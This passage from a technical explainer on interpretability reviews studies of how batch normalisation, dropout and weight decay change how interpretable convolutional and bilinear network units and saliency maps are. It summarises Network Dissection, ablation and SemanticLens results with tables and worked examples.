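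Still, the score does measure something specific to individual units. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of that layer, mixing them as in the example above, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. The longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also tests whether the mixing makes the task harder to learn. After retraining, the later layers reached an accuracy of 51.7 per cent with the rotated units and 51.9 per cent with the original ones. A network can therefore predict about equally well whether or not its units match concepts.

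### Batch normalisation in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. The standard version had dropout in its fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones.

| Version of AlexNet | Accuracy (%) | Detectors compared with the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three further copies | 50.0 | Similar number |
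| Without dropout | 49.2 | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalisation in every convolutional layer | 50.5 | Far fewer |

They plot the number of detectors for each version but don't give exact counts. The copies of the standard network that started from different initial weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the large drop with batch normalisation probably isn't due to chance. The version with batch normalisation was also the most accurate.

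They guess that batch normalisation makes it easy for the network to rotate its internal axes during training. Suppose two uncorrelated values have variances of 9 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two values with a correlation of 0.8. If both variances are 1, the values remain uncorrelated after any rotation, so no pair of axes stands out. Training might then settle on axes that each mix several concepts.

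This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and they did not test it. Batch normalisation equalises the units' variances but does not remove correlations between them. The ReLU also acts on each unit separately, so the network's axes still differ from arbitrary directions.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, give a clearer picture of what the units do instead. They measured a unit's class selectivity by

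$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average value for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered selectivity but raised the mutual information between a unit and the class, which is how much the unit's value reveals about the label.

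These two results are compatible because a less selective unit can provide more information. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for just one class has a selectivity of 1 and provides 0.47 bits. A unit that is equally active for five of the classes is harder to name and has a selectivity of only 0.38, but it provides a full bit.

Units that are easy to interpret may not be the ones that matter most. When Morcos and colleagues removed single units from the CIFAR-10 networks, removing more selective units tended to affect the loss less (a rank correlation of −0.43).

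### Does it matter which layer has dropout?

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) objected that an average over all classes hides what a unit does. (Three of the four researchers also worked on Network Dissection, so the two studies are not independent.) They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms.

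The measure of class information in a unit was the largest fall for any single class. Batch normalisation reduced this measure throughout the convolutional layers, with similar overall accuracy. Dropout also reduced it when applied to the last convolutional layer, removing half the channels at each training step, and sharply reduced the number of units in that layer that matched a concept.

This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, in which AlexNet had more object detectors with dropout than without it. Much of the difference probably comes from where dropout was applied. Bau and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer but applied dropout only in later layers, so the units they examined were never dropped during training. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the same units they examined.

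If a class depends on a single unit and dropout removes half the units, the network loses that information half the time. If four units carry the same information, all four are missing only about 6 per cent of the time. Dropout therefore favours spreading information across units in the layer where it acts, much as it spreads weight over redundant features in linear regression. But in the layer below, which had no dropout, removing a single unit did more damage to individual classes than in the standard network.

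The location of the dropout may not fully explain the results. The standard network already had dropout in its fully connected layers, so the altered network had more dropout in total, and its accuracy was 2 per cent lower. Some of its units may have matched concepts less well because the network had learned less. Moving the same amount of dropout from one layer to another would show how much location matters, but neither study did this.

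Dropout can spread information over several copies of a unit without making any of them less clear. Suppose a unit $h$ feeds into the output with a weight of 1, and dropout leads the network to use four copies with a weight of 0.25 each. Each copy matches a concept as well as the original did, and the input gradient is unchanged, but removing one copy removes only a quarter of the effect. The loss of concept detectors in Zhou and colleagues' network suggests that dropout did more than make copies.

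Networks also seem to make no more copies than dropout requires. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 10, 20 or 30 per cent dropout. Networks that had memorised random labels tolerated the removal of units up to about the dropout rate, then lost accuracy quickly. Networks trained on the real labels were much more robust beyond that point, and the dropout rate made little difference.

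### Clearer units and more copies

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) found that dropout can make units clearer. For each unit, a separate vision model turns the 50 images that activate it most into vectors, so the method needs no fixed list of concepts. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, so it is high if the images resemble one another. Polysemanticity is high if the images split into two dissimilar groups. Redundancy is the average similarity between each unit and the unit most like it. In user studies, people's ratings of clarity agreed well with the computed scores.

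The study trained four networks on a small part of ImageNet, with and without 40 per cent dropout, and scored the units in the last layer before the output. Each entry gives the percentage without dropout, then with it.

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet50 | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
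| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |

Dropout barely affected the residual networks, but it made the units in both VGG networks clearer and more redundant. For example, one unit in the plain VGG network responded to both feathers and sunsets, while the most similar unit in the network with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers.

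The extra redundancy fits the argument about copies. The units also became more specific, which is harder to explain because Zhou and colleagues found that dropout scattered class information. The two studies used different measures, layers and numbers of classes, any of which could matter. Batch normalisation doesn't explain why dropout had so little effect on the residual networks, because dropout also improved clarity in the VGG network with batch normalisation.

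The table also supports the earlier finding on batch normalisation, which came from a different team using a different measure. Batch normalisation lowered VGG-13's clarity by 6.3 points without dropout and by 7.5 points with it. However, the network with both regularisers did best on polysemanticity, with the lowest score of all.

Directly penalising the absolute values of the units' activations improved clarity more than dropout did. Dreyer and colleagues found that this penalty raised clarity by 9 to 15 points in all four networks, including the residual ones. They left weight decay to future work.

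### Weight decay in bilinear networks

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did study weight decay, but they looked at patterns in the weights instead of single units. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. It computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry, so each class's logit can be written as

$$f(x) = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

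Here $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are perpendicular patterns that we can draw as images, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ determine how much each pattern contributes. For the digit 5, for example, two of the main patterns respond to the horizontal stroke at the top.

Researchers tried several regularisers on small networks trained on MNIST. Weight decay pushed the many small eigenvalues towards zero but hardly changed the eigenvectors. This leaves fewer patterns to inspect without making the main ones any clearer. Dropout had no visible effect, even at rates above 0.5, though they suspect this might change in larger networks.

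Random noise in the training images helped most. Without it, the main patterns included isolated pixels near the edges of the image, a sign of overfitting. With more noise, the patterns looked more like parts of digits. To measure this, Pearce and colleagues estimated how many entries of a list really count by

$$\left(\frac{\sum_i |a_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}\right)^2$$

which is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and $k$ if $k$ entries are equally large. Noise reduced the number of pixels that counted in each main pattern but increased the number of patterns that counted. Weight decay reduced the number of patterns and had little effect on the pixels.

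Weight decay probably removes weak patterns for the same reason it removed the weak feature in the earlier two-layer example, since each pattern's contribution is also a product of several weights. The match is not exact, because these networks used AdamW instead of an L2 penalty.

The formula also connects the patterns to the input gradient, which is

$$\nabla f(x) = 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

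Suppose one eigenvalue is 1, another 500 are 0.02 each, and $v_i \cdot x = 1$ for all of them. The main pattern contributes a vector of length 2 to the gradient, and the weak ones together contribute a vector of length 0.89. Setting the weak eigenvalues to zero would remove their contribution, which may well look like grain in the gradient map, and leave the main pattern unchanged. Weight decay could therefore make the map cleaner without making any single pattern easier to interpret. Pearce and colleagues did not measure input gradients, so this is a prediction.

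### When the two kinds of interpretability conflict

Batch normalisation shows the clearest conflict between interpretable units and clear input gradients. It made units harder to interpret in AlexNet and VGG, but it improved the saliency maps of networks with an exponential first layer trained on artificial DNA. The networks and data differed, and none of the studies measured both kinds of interpretability in the same network. The two may not conflict on photographs, because batch normalisation also made gradient maps grainier there.

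The mechanism is better understood for dropout. The input gradient adds up the effects of all the units, so it does not depend on whether one unit or four copies represent a concept. Someone studying individual units might therefore leave dropout out of the layer of interest and use it in later layers, where it was associated with more object detectors in AlexNet. There is no evidence that this would also make the saliency maps clearer.
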